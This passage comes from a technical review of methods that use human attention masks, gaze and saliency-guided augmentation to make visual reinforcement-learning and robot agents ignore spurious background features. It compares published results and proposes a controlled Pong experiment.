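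Their explanation is that the shuffled copies give the network more pictures of the objects, so it also becomes better at recognising them. This fits the higher accuracy on the original images. Researchers who see only an improved score under a visual shift could easily credit it to reduced reliance on spurious features when much of it comes from better recognition.

Saliency maps would not have answered the question either, because the share of saliency on the object was only weakly related to accuracy on changed backgrounds, with $R^2$ between 0.08 and 0.4 across the three datasets.

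### Robots in new rooms

The strongest results under real visual shifts come from robots, most of which learned by imitation. In *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*, Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024) tested eight tasks in three new scenes. Without augmentation, the policies succeeded 55 per cent of the time on average. Distorting colours and shifting images slightly, applied uniformly, raised this to 70 per cent. Detecting the objects automatically and generating new backgrounds raised it to 75 per cent, and replacing the green screen with random textures raised it to 91 per cent.

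The choice of texture had a large effect. On two of the tasks, the success rate was 48 per cent with no replacement, 65 with plain colours, 66 with computer-generated noise and 87 with a varied set of textures. Switching from plain colours to varied textures thus helped at least as much as switching from no replacement to plain colours. EXPAND used only blur, so its results may be a poor guide to what better alterations could achieve.

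In a small reinforcement learning experiment in the same paper, a different robot had to take the lid off a saucepan, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It started with 24 demonstrations, then explored for 20 minutes in front of a green screen. In one new scene, the policy trained without augmentation succeeded 12 per cent of the time, and the policy trained with random textures succeeded 64 per cent.

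This experiment includes almost everything relevant to the question: a person separates the relevant objects from the background, training alters the background, the agent learns from reward, and the test takes place somewhere new. But it covers only one task, one new scene and two policies. Both policies trained in front of the green screen, so the unaugmented one had seen only a plain green background while exploring. Its 12 per cent may be worse than a robot trained in an ordinary room would manage. The experiment also didn't test uniform augmentation, so we can't tell how much of the result depended on knowing where the background was.

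In *RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a person draws boxes on just one frame per task. Software matches the boxed objects to the other recordings, tracks them, and places them on generated backgrounds. In tests that changed the background, lighting and surrounding objects together, three robots succeeded 67, 47 and 60 per cent of the time, against 42, 31 and 34 per cent for the best rival method. These robots learned by imitation. The method also trains the image network to give similar outputs for the same object in different pictures, so the boxes and new backgrounds alone don't account for the whole difference.

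A reward-trained agent can also be corrected without augmentation. Delfosse and colleagues used simulated expert guidance to correct the misaligned Pong agent, but their guided agents work with a list of objects and relations.

### The missing experiment

No published study up to October 2026 seems to have trained an agent from reward while altering the parts of its images that people had not marked, then tested it on unseen visual changes with controls for the marks themselves. The green-screen robot study is the closest.

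Controls are necessary because human guidance can appear to work for the wrong reason. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined two methods that use human marks to train networks to answer questions about pictures. When the researchers replaced the marks with regions people had considered unimportant, the results stayed within 0.3 per cent of the originals. Other studies found that real marks matter. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) showed this for image classification by comparing them with random noise and inverted maps. *GazeAct* (2026) found that, for robots trained by imitation, real gaze beat uniform, central and automatically predicted targets on every task. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects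 altered images by chance, to check whether the feedback causes the improvement.

The two-number image shows how random masks could help. Ordinary training left 90 per cent of the output coming from the background. Suppose that half the training images are altered copies, and a coin toss decides whether each copy has its background or its object randomised, with the other kept. The best weights are then $(1/2, 1/6)$. The policy is still right on every original image, and the background's share has dropped to 50 per cent without anyone knowing which entry was the object. A correct mask would reduce that share to zero. An agent trained with human-guided augmentation must therefore do more than beat an agent trained without augmentation to show that the human marks were useful.

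Pong would be convenient for the experiment because Blüml and colleagues already provide altered versions of it. The training game could include an extra bar at the edge of the screen that correctly predicts where the ball will arrive 95 per cent of the time. The trainers would see the bar while marking, so the study would also record how often they mistake it for something relevant. All the agents below would learn from reward, and all except the first would also receive the same number of verdicts.

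| Training | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Normal learning speed and reliance on the bar |
| Verdicts without marks | The baseline for judging the marks |
| Human masks | The effect of real marks, including mistakes |
| Correct masks from the game's memory | What perfect marks could achieve |
| Random masks of equal area | Whether it matters where the marks are |
| Human masks taken from other frames | Whether marks must fit the frame or only cover the usual places |
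| Human masks with the bar added | Whether the benefit comes from altering the bar |
| Whole frame altered | How well uniform augmentation does |
| Bar moved at random during training | How much reliance could be removed with full control of the game |

The random masks should have the same number and sizes of boxes as the human ones, and stay in place across the four frames of an observation. If the boxes cover 5 per cent of the screen, a random mask will leave a small ball intact only about one time in twenty. Random masks could therefore do badly just because they damage the ball, so the agent with human masks would have to beat both the agent with random masks and the agent that received verdicts alone.

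Adding the bar to the human masks gives a clearer comparison, because the masks still protect the ball equally well but leave the spurious correlation in place. If agents trained with these masks learn just as fast but fail when the bar moves at random, then faster learning and reduced reliance on the bar have different causes.

After training, the researchers would test each agent with the bar moving at random, with a new background, and against the frozen opponent. They should not use any of these versions to choose settings or design the training alterations. Chang and colleagues similarly left one type of background swap out of their ImageNet-9 comparison because the test images had been made the same way.

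The test against the frozen opponent needs two kinds of mask, one that always includes both paddles and one that leaves out the opponent's paddle as the ball approaches the agent.

The study would report learning speed, reliance and generalisation separately. To measure reliance on the bar, the researchers would move only the bar in a fixed set of frames and compute $D$, the change in action probabilities defined earlier. Ideally, they would compare agents with similar training scores by their returns in the altered games.

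Five runs per condition, as in EXPAND's main experiments, are enough to detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more, with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 17 runs per condition. Since human time is expensive, it would make sense to test the scripted masks first and bring in people only if correct masks reduce reliance on spurious features. Several trainers should then mark the same frames, with separate agents trained on each person's masks, so that differences between people can be told apart from differences between runs.

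## Do other ways of training on human attention work better?

Augmentation uses a human mask to decide which pixels to alter. Researchers have also used masks to filter the policy's input, to steer the network's internal activity, and to pretrain the layers that turn pixels into features (the image encoder). The few direct comparisons with augmentation have mixed results. In imitation learning, steering the activity towards human gaze did better than blurring images by gaze. A similar attention-matching method in reward-based learning learned no usable policy on tasks where the augmentation method EXPAND did well.

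### Three places to use a mask

*AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) filters the input using predicted gaze. It trains one network to predict where a player would look and a second, the policy, to predict the player's action. One branch of the policy receives the game frame, and the other receives the frame multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the predicted gaze map, which darkens the regions a player would ignore. The network averages the two branches. The unfiltered branch supplies things that a player remembers without looking at them, but it leaves every spurious feature available to the policy. The gaze predictor has to keep running while the policy plays.

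GABRIL, the 2025 method from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, needs gaze only during training. It divides the policy into an encoder $\psi$ and an action predictor $f$, so that $\pi(o) = f(\psi(o))$. The encoder's last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, with many channels at each position. A fixed function $\phi$ takes their absolute values, averages them over the channels, applies a softmax over the positions and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The loss is

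$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi) + \frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i\|_F^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the gaze mask for frame $i$, $N$ is the number of frames, $M$ is the number of pixels in a mask, and the squared norm adds up the squared differences over all pixels.

The two maps cannot match exactly, because the softmax makes the activity add up to 1 over the grid, while the gaze mask has a maximum of 1 and usually adds up to more. For example, if the gaze mask on a grid of four positions is $(1, 0.6, 0.2, 0)$, the closest map that adds up to 1 is $(0.7, 0.3, 0, 0)$. The loss therefore draws activity towards the centre of the person's gaze and away from the edges of the mask.

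In ViSaRL, Liang and colleagues use the mask earlier, to pretrain the image encoder. A network trained on a few clicked images predicts a saliency map for every image in a dataset. A transformer encoder then receives a random quarter of the patches from an image and its map, and learns to reconstruct the rest. To complete the map from patches of the image, it must learn which objects people consider relevant. Liang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train only the policy on top of it. In the full method, the encoder also receives the predicted saliency map during reinforcement learning.

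### What GABRIL's proposition requires

Banayeeanzade and colleagues justify their loss with a proposition about robust policies. If $\phi(\psi(o))$ equals the gaze $g$ exactly and $\phi$ is invertible, one can recover the encoder's output from the gaze, so

$$\pi(o) = f(\phi^{-1}(g)).$$

The action then depends on the image only through the gaze. The other assumption, described earlier, is that irrelevant factors do not influence gaze. Under both assumptions, changing these factors affects neither the gaze nor the distribution of actions, so the policy is robust to them.

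They acknowledge that both assumptions fail in practice. Experts get distracted, and an encoder that held only what gaze reveals would discard information the policy needs. For example, someone looking at an enemy may be about to shoot it or run from it. The function $\phi$ also discards most of the encoder's output, reducing 3,136 activations to 49 numbers in the standard Atari network. The proposition gives a reason to try the loss, but it does not guarantee that the trained policies are robust.

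A model can rely on the background even when its activity map is almost entirely on the object, because the action predictor can amplify a weak signal. Ordinary training on the two-number image $(s, 3s)$, where the first number is the object and the second is the background, ends with weights of $(0.1, 0.3)$. Each weight can be split between an encoder and an action predictor. If the encoder multiplies the object by 10 and the background by 0.01, the activations are $10s$ and $0.03s$. The action predictor then multiplies these by 0.01 and 30. More than 99 per cent of the activity is on the object, but the background still supplies 90 per cent of the output. Gradient descent may rarely find such a solution, but GABRIL's loss doesn't exclude it.

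### Scores in Atari

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on 1,335 minutes of play by three amateurs in eight games. Adding the gaze filter raised action-prediction accuracy from 46.0 to 61.6 per cent in Seaquest and from 54.6 to 70.6 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, but made no difference in River Raid. The average game score rose in all eight games, including from 252 to 789 in Seaquest and from 1.6 to 19.9 in Breakout.

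These gains may have causes other than ignoring irrelevant features. Zhang and colleagues point out that Seaquest often shows two identical enemies, and the player's gaze shows which one they are dealing with. Gaze then helps the network choose between two relevant objects. The gaze predictor receives four frames and a measure of motion, while the paper describes the policy's input as the current frame. If that means a single frame, the gaze map may also give the policy information about where things are moving.

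Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested for reliance more directly. They trained policies on 15 games in a normal version and in a confounded version, which shows the previous action on the training frames. For each method and game, they trained eight policies and evaluated each with 100 random seeds. They compared GABRIL with several other methods:

- ViSaRL's saliency channel, which adds the gaze map to the input but leaves out the pretraining
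- AGIL
- the contrastive method, which trains on images blurred by gaze
- CGL, which penalises a policy for neglecting regions that people look at
- GRIL, which trains the network to predict gaze coordinates as well as actions
- GMD, which uses gaze to decide which activations to switch off at random during training
- OREO, which randomly hides whole objects during training and uses no human marks

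The table shows each method's average gain over plain behaviour cloning. The last column, calculated from the published game scores, gives the ratio of each method's confounded score to its own normal score, averaged over the games.

| Method | Gain, normal | Gain, confounded | Share of normal score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Saliency channel | −11.8% | −1.4% | 78% |
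| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% | 74% |
| Contrastive | 1.3% | 0.6% | 70% |
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% | 70% |
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% | 75% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% | 75% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 69% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 78% |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% | 77% |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 76% |

Showing the previous action in the frames lowered plain cloning's score by about 30 per cent and GABRIL's by about 22 per cent, so GABRIL seems to reduce reliance on this cue, but most of the loss remains. Roughly half of GABRIL's 27 per cent gain over plain cloning in the confounded games also appears in the normal games, so that half probably reflects better play in general. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL trained on confounded frames still scored below plain cloning trained on normal frames.

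The saliency channel kept the same share of its score as GABRIL, although it played worse than plain cloning in both versions. CGL kept no larger a share than plain cloning, which makes sense because its loss penalises the agent for ignoring what people look at but not for attending to anything else. However, *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, the paper that introduced CGL, reported an average gain of 95 per cent over behaviour cloning in 20 games and better results than AGIL. The ranking of these methods evidently depends a lot on the recordings and the implementation.

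The abstract describes GABRIL's improvement over behaviour cloning as "around 179% more" than that of other baselines. This figure seems to come from adding the gains in the normal and confounded games. GMD with GABRIL gained 22.7 per cent in the normal games and 32.7 per cent in the confounded ones, a total of 55.4. The best rivals were OREO in the normal games, with 13.0, and GMD in the confounded ones, with 17.9, a total of 30.9. The combined method's gain was therefore 179 per cent of the rivals' gain, or 79 per cent more. GABRIL alone tied with OREO in the normal games and gained about 51 per cent more than GMD in the confounded ones.

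### Driving with gaze

Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, introduced the contrastive method. It makes two copies of each camera image $x$. One copy, $x_{\text{out}}$, blurs the regions that the driver did not look at, and the other, $x_{\text{in}}$, blurs the regions that the driver did look at. If $h$ is the network's output, the loss is

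$$\max\big(\|h(x) - h(x_{\text{out}})\|^2 - \|h(x) - h(x_{\text{in}})\|^2 + \alpha,\; 0\big).$$

The loss is zero when blurring the gazed-at regions changes the output by at least a margin $\alpha$ more than blurring the rest. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is zero if the squared changes are 1 for the scenery and 3 for the road, but also if they are 10 and 12. The policy can therefore still rely heavily on the scenery if it relies even more on the road. EXPAND's invariance loss would penalise the change caused by blurring the scenery in both cases.

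Biswas and colleagues recorded about 70 minutes of usable virtual-reality driving in the CARLA simulator and fine-tuned an existing cloned policy. Its driving score was 7.01 before fine-tuning, 7.81 after training on the additional human driving, and 9.61 when training also included the gaze loss. The middle score serves as a control that separates the benefit of gaze from that of more data. All three scores are low on a scale up to 100, and the extended abstract does not report how much the scores varied between runs.

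Adding the gaze loss raised the overlap between the policy's saliency and the drivers' gaze from 0.12 to 0.18. The saliency measure is a modified version of Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, and the training loss uses the same kind of blur, so part of the increase comes directly from training on something close to the test.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used CARLA. They recorded 71 minutes of driving, with 20 demonstrations for each of 10 tasks that seemed likely to produce causal confusion, and trained one model per method. GABRIL outperformed plain cloning by 8.2 per cent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 per cent on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The contrastive method came second. GABRIL also trains much faster, because it runs the encoder once per image and doesn't need blurred copies.

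The 76 per cent in the abstract is how much larger GABRIL's gain in CARLA was than the next best method's. If GABRIL's average gain was about 8.4 per cent, the next best method's would have been about 4.7. The paper shows the other methods' scores only in a bar chart, so this is hard to check exactly. With only one model per method, the differences may also partly reflect chance in training.

The similar gains on familiar and new routes suggest that GABRIL improved driving in general. If GABRIL had mainly stopped the policy from relying on the weather, the gain should have been larger where the weather changed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method is not designed for the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats past actions, because that confusion occurs over time as well as across the image.

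### When the agent learns from reward

ViSaRL has the most encouraging results for reward-based learning. Liang and colleagues trained agents with soft actor-critic on four simulated robot tasks, with three seeds per method. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Encoder and use of saliency | Reach | Open drawer | Open faucet | Open door | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, none | 40 | 18 | 82 | 42 | 45.5 |
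| Convolutional, image filtered by saliency | 38 | 10 | 72 | 22 | 35.5 |
| Convolutional, saliency as extra channel | 52 | 48 | 86 | 48 | 58.5 |
| Pretrained transformer, none | 50 | 84 | 18 | 36 | 47.0 |
| Pretrained transformer, saliency in pretraining only | 48 | 88 | 40 | 52 | 57.0 |
| Pretrained transformer, saliency in pretraining and policy learning | 62 | 94 | 62 | 64 | 70.5 |

The paper gives the last average as 65, but the four success rates average 70.5. Filtering the image made the convolutional agent worse, whereas adding the same saliency map as an extra channel helped. If a filter removes too much, later layers cannot recover what was lost, which may be why AGIL also keeps an unfiltered branch. Saliency helped in three of the four tasks even when Liang and colleagues used it only in pretraining, though the faucet results varied a lot between seeds.

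Neither depth estimates nor surface-direction estimates, used in place of the saliency maps, consistently improved on the image alone, so adding an input isn't enough by itself. A saliency network trained on general photographs highlighted the robot arm but missed the drawer handle, which suggests that the task-specific clicks helped.

Liang and colleagues then tested agents on four control tasks with changed colours or videos in the background. ViSaRL's average return was 870 with new colours and 748 with videos. RAD, which trains with simple image alterations such as cropping, averaged 729 and 534, and CURL, which learns features by comparing altered images, averaged 665 and 501. In the ordinary versions of the tasks, ViSaRL beat the next best method by only about 4 per cent on average, so it seems to have made agents more robust as well as better at the task.

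However, this comparison doesn't include the same pretrained transformer without saliency, so the advantage could come partly from the encoder. The saliency predictor also runs during the test, giving the policy a fresh estimate of where the relevant objects are. This helps the policy cope with a new background, so its success there doesn't show that it has learned to ignore the old one.

On a real robot arm, policies trained by behaviour cloning succeeded in 27 of 40 trials with saliency and 14 of 40 without it. Two of the four tasks included distracting objects, but the trials did not compare the same task with and without them.

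Attention matching did much worse in EXPAND's experiments. Guan and colleagues built a baseline, Attention-Align, from a Q-learning network with a module that produces a saliency map. Besides the usual losses from reward and verdicts, they penalised the squared difference between this map and the trainer's boxes. The agents learned no usable policy in any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues also adapted AGIL to use boxes and reward. This version did better than learning without boxes in Pong but worse in the other four tasks.

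They suggest that predicting the human mask may conflict with seeking reward, and that deep reinforcement learning may be too unstable for this kind of loss. Matching could suit behaviour cloning better for several reasons.

In behaviour cloning, the images, actions and gaze come from the same person at the same moments, so the gaze helps explain the action the network must predict. The correct action for each image is also fixed. A Q-learning agent, however, collects new images as it improves, and its targets include its own estimate of future return. A loss that changes the encoder also changes those estimates, so an error can feed into later targets.

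The human mask may also leave out information that a Q-value needs. A trainer marks what justifies the next action, but a Q-value must predict the whole future return. In Seaquest, the oxygen bar may be irrelevant to whether the submarine should dodge a shark now, but it affects how many points the agent can still earn. A matching loss discourages the network from representing the bar. EXPAND avoids part of this conflict by leaving the images in its reward update unaltered, and ViSaRL avoids it by finishing pretraining before the agent starts learning from reward.

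A simpler explanation is that Attention-Align was badly tuned. Guan and colleagues took its loss weight of 0.1 from earlier work on supervised learning. Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for good settings and settled on weights of 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for CARLA, a 100,000-fold difference. Failure at one untuned weight is therefore weak evidence against attention matching in general. Training the same network with the matching weight set to zero would show whether the loss or the saliency module caused the failure. Trying GABRIL's loss on a reward-based agent would be a fairer test of attention matching.

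### Better maps and better accuracy

Training agents to match human attention also tends to produce sensible-looking activity maps. On GABRIL's project page, Banayeeanzade and colleagues show a driving agent, trained by behavioural cloning, whose activity falls on the side street's traffic lights. They call this a clear sign of causal confusion. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the agent may still behave the same way after its map is corrected.

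Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this with two datasets of chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the hospital where the image came from predicted the diagnosis 90 per cent of the time in training. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray likewise predicted the diagnosis in training. The test data reversed both correlations. The mask for hearts was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the masks for pneumonia were boxes around the affected areas.

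They compared several ways of using the masks. GradMask and RRR penalise saliency outside the mask. ActDiff, which resembles EXPAND's invariance loss, penalises differences between the network's internal features for an image and for a copy whose pixels outside the mask are shuffled. An adversarial version trains the network so that a second network cannot distinguish the original's features from the copy's. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies.

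The table shows AUC (0.5 is chance) and the overlap between the mask and a gradient-based saliency map, both averaged over ten seeds. The columns marked "no link" show AUC when neither the training nor the test images contained the planted correlation.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
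| Plain | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

For hearts, GradMask improved the overlap considerably but recovered only 0.04 of the 0.23 in AUC lost to the planted correlation. Training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC with slightly less overlap, but its results varied more between seeds. For pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC at chance level, while ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 with slightly less overlap than plain training. Across all seeds, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relation between overlap and AUC in either X-ray dataset.

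The relation did hold in an artificial dataset where the network had to count crosses and a box in the corner revealed the answer. The box was in a separate location from the crosses, as with the spurious feature in the two-number image, so a mask could separate them. In X-rays, the hospital or the viewing direction can also affect how the heart and lungs look, so the network can find the spurious feature inside the mask.

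The improvements may be somewhat inflated, because Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation images with the reversed correlation. Someone who didn't know about the spurious feature couldn't build such a validation set. The masks could also hurt performance. Without the planted correlations, ActDiff's AUC was 0.30 lower than plain training's for hearts and 0.16 lower for pneumonia.

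## How much can be gained without human marks?

Methods that need no human marks already work well, at least when a test changes only the scenery. In robot experiments, blending random photographs into whole training images recovered most of the success that policies had lost to new backgrounds and clutter. Using the policy's own saliency to decide where to blend recovered some of the rest. Human-guided augmentation has to outperform these methods to justify the work of marking. It probably has the best chance when a correlation from training no longer holds in the test, because a policy that already relies on a spurious feature gives it high saliency, and a method guided by that saliency will leave that feature unaltered.

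### Altering the whole image

In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) set out to fix a problem caused by adding altered images directly to PPO's training data. PPO weights each recorded action by its probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Before the first update these are the same policy, so the ratio should be 1. But if the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.67 on the real frame and 0.24 on the altered copy, the ratio is 0.24/0.67, or 0.36, even though the policy hasn't changed.

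Their method, DrAC (data-regularised actor-critic), computes PPO's objective from the original images only. The altered copies $f(s)$ appear in two invariance losses, one for the policy $\pi$ and one for the critic's estimate of future return $V$:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\Big[KL\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big) + \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2\Big].$$

The best-performing version, UCB-DrAC, also chooses the alteration automatically. It picks from a list of eight, including cropping, rotation and colour changes, and favours those followed by higher returns in recent training, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. A person has to write the list but doesn't have to know what matters in the game.

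Raileanu and colleagues followed the standard protocol on all 16 Procgen games, with ten seeds. UCB-DrAC's average score was 40 per cent higher than PPO's in testing and 19 per cent higher in training. The median test gain was only 18.5 per cent, so a few games account for much of the average. Using DrAC with random cropping in every game gave an average gain of 33 per cent. A method that doesn't alter images, and only changes how often the agent practises each level, gave 28 per cent.

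They also measured reliance on the background separately, which few papers do, by changing the background theme in observations from the training levels and comparing the action probabilities before and after. The average difference, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for training on altered images without the two losses, and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. Reliance was therefore roughly a third lower with UCB-DrAC than with PPO. It's hard to tell how much this contributed to the better test scores, because the new levels have new layouts as well as new backgrounds. Cropping, which doesn't change any colours or patterns, was the best alteration in half the games.

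For simulated robots, researchers often use a stronger alteration called random overlay, which blends an unrelated photograph into the whole frame. SODA (soft data augmentation, 2021) trains the encoder to produce similar features for an image and its overlaid copy, separately from learning the task. SVEA, also from 2021, uses altered images when estimating Q-values but not when computing the targets for those estimates.

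*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) compared SODA and SVEA with plain soft actor-critic (SAC) on five tasks from a standard benchmark. The agents trained in one fixed scene. When a video replaced the background, SODA and SVEA both averaged 836 and SAC averaged 286. When the video also replaced the ground and the shadows, the averages dropped to 430 for SODA, 468 for SVEA and 125 for SAC.

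Results on single tasks are less reliable than these averages suggest. Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, ran SVEA with random overlay on the same five tasks and got a similar average, 510, in the harder test. But their SVEA agent scored 660 at spinning an object with a finger, compared with 307 in Bertoin and colleagues' tests, and 203 at balancing a pole, compared with 401. Both differences are several times the standard deviation between runs in either paper. Minor differences in settings may be responsible. When Bertoin and colleagues made the agent repeat each action for four steps instead of two, their own method's score on the finger task fell from 822 to 540. An improvement of 10 or 20 per cent on one task, from three or five runs, is therefore weak evidence for a method.

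### Letting the policy choose what to protect

Several methods protect part of the image, as human-guided augmentation does, but take the mask from the policy. If $o$ is the original image and $o'$ is an altered copy or an unrelated image, the policy trains on

$$\tilde o = M \odot o + (1 - M) \odot o',$$

where $M$ is high wherever the policy's own saliency is high.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, introduced one of these methods, TLDA (task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation). It blurs a small spot around each pixel $(i,j)$ to get $\Phi(o,i,j)$, then divides the change in the action probabilities by the change in the image:

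$$K_{ij} = \frac{D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \Phi(o,i,j)),\, \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)}{d(\Phi(o,i,j),\, o)}.$$

The numerator equals $D$, the earlier measure of how far a change in the image moves the action probabilities. TLDA leaves pixels unchanged if their $K$ is at least the average and alters the rest. In practice Yuan and colleagues tested only every fifth pixel, treated the denominator as constant and used a different distance in the numerator, so the result is close to an ordinary blur-based saliency map.

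A useful control protected random patches instead of salient ones. This slowed learning or lowered the final score in some tasks, so the position of the protected region matters. The reported results for this control cover only performance in the training scene, not in new scenes.

TLDA, which protects salient pixels from alteration, scored best in 7 of 10 tests with new colours or video backgrounds. But when the published scores are averaged, it beat SVEA, which protects nothing, by more than 15 points only on video backgrounds altered with random convolution, which passes the image through a layer of random weights. There TLDA averaged 737 and SVEA 593. With random overlay, they averaged 741 and 736 on video backgrounds. On new colours, they were within 15 points of each other with either alteration. Protecting salient pixels seems to have mainly helped with an alteration that worked badly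 on its own.

The difference was larger in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a brick. DrQ, which trains with small image shifts, had the highest training score, 136, but scored 0.8 when the platform changed colour. TLDA scored 124 in training and 89 on the new platform. In the CARLA driving simulator, TLDA completed 100 metres in 52 per cent of training runs, but in an average of about 12 per cent of runs across four new kinds of weather. SVEA's figures were 49 and 4 per cent. The new weather included slippery roads, so some of the drop may not be due to vision.

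#### Saliency as a training target

SGQN (saliency-guided Q-networks), from Bertoin and colleagues, adds two losses to SAC. The first compares the Q-value of the full image with the Q-value of a copy that keeps only the most salient 2 or 5 per cent of the image:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M_\rho,\, a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The second trains the network to use an overlaid image to predict which pixels were salient in the original. The table shows average scores over the five tasks when Bertoin and colleagues used these losses separately and together.

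| Training | Original scene | New background | New background, ground and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the first loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with saliency prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Adding the first loss to saliency prediction doubled the score in the hardest test but made no difference in the original scene, where the agents had trained, so general skill can't explain the gain. This is among the clearest evidence that a method without human marks can improve robustness separately from how well an agent learns its task.

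Bertoin and colleagues still used a little human judgement, because they looked briefly at example masks to choose what share of pixels to keep. When they kept 5 per cent instead of 2 in the pole-balancing task, the score in the hardest test fell from 569 to 457.

#### Generated backgrounds

Lee and Hwang's method, DGA2, fills the less salient areas with scenes from Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. DGA2 measures each pixel's saliency by the size of the Q-value's gradient there, scaled to between 0 and 1, and raises it to the power 0.3 to set how much of the original pixel to keep. A pixel with 1 per cent of the maximum saliency still keeps a quarter of its original value, so the protection is quite broad.

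DGA2 also controls how quickly the scenes change. If the agent's return has improved since the last episode, DGA2 mixes fresh noise into the input from which Stable Diffusion makes the scene, with more noise for larger improvements. If the return hasn't improved, the scene stays the same. When the return reaches a new maximum, DGA2 starts again from entirely new noise.

In the hardest video test, SAC averaged 136 with no augmentation, 351 with random overlay and 616 with DGA2, over three seeds. Combining DGA2 with SVEA raised the average to 705. SGQN had averaged 748 on the same tasks three years earlier, but Lee and Hwang's table for these tasks doesn't include it. SVEA's results differ between the two papers, so their scores can't safely be compared directly. DGA2 also differs from random overlay in both the source of the new images and the use of saliency, so the gain over overlay can't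 be credited to either one alone.

#### Saliency in behaviour cloning

RoboSaGA applies the idea to robots that learn by behaviour cloning, so its results are not direct evidence about agents that learn from reward. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026). The 2026 date refers to an online posting in August. They had presented the method at a conference in November 2024, and the proceedings version appeared in 2025.

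The blending rule for an image $x$ and an unrelated image $x_0$ is

$$x^* = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot x_0, \qquad m = \min(g,\, 0.8),$$

where $g$ is the saliency of each pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1. Because of the limit of 0.8, even the most salient pixel takes a fifth of its value from the unrelated image.

Zhuang and colleagues tested three kinds of cloned policy on four simulated tasks. They define the performance gap as the original-scene success rate of a policy trained with random cropping, minus the tested method's success rate in the changed scene.

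| Training | Gap with new backgrounds | Gap with distracting objects | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cropping and colour jitter | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Cropping and SODA | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Cropping and random overlay | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Cropping and RoboSaGA | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In one pick-and-place task on a real robot, with 20 trials per result, the mean gaps were 0.71 with cropping, 0.18 with overlay and 0.05 with RoboSaGA. In both settings, overlay alone gave about four fifths of the improvement from cropping to RoboSaGA, so a human mask should be compared with overlay. EXPAND's boxes worked better than blurring or cropping the whole frame, but Guan and colleagues did not test them against overlay.

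This gap differs from the usual generalisation gap because it compares every method with the same cropping baseline, so a method that improves the policy everywhere will also shrink it. One real-robot policy had a gap of −0.08, partly because RoboSaGA had raised success in the original scene from 70 to 85 per cent.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried protecting the salient regions completely and replacing everything else, which is closest to what a human mask does. With distracting objects, this worked as well as RoboSaGA (both had a gap of 0.06), while overlay had a gap of 0.31. With new backgrounds, complete protection did much worse, with a gap of 0.55, compared with 0.21 for overlay and 0.13 for RoboSaGA. They attribute the poor result to leaving the important regions untouched. The same problem could affect augmentation with human boxes, and a faint overlay inside the boxes would be easy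 to try.

### When the policy protects the wrong feature

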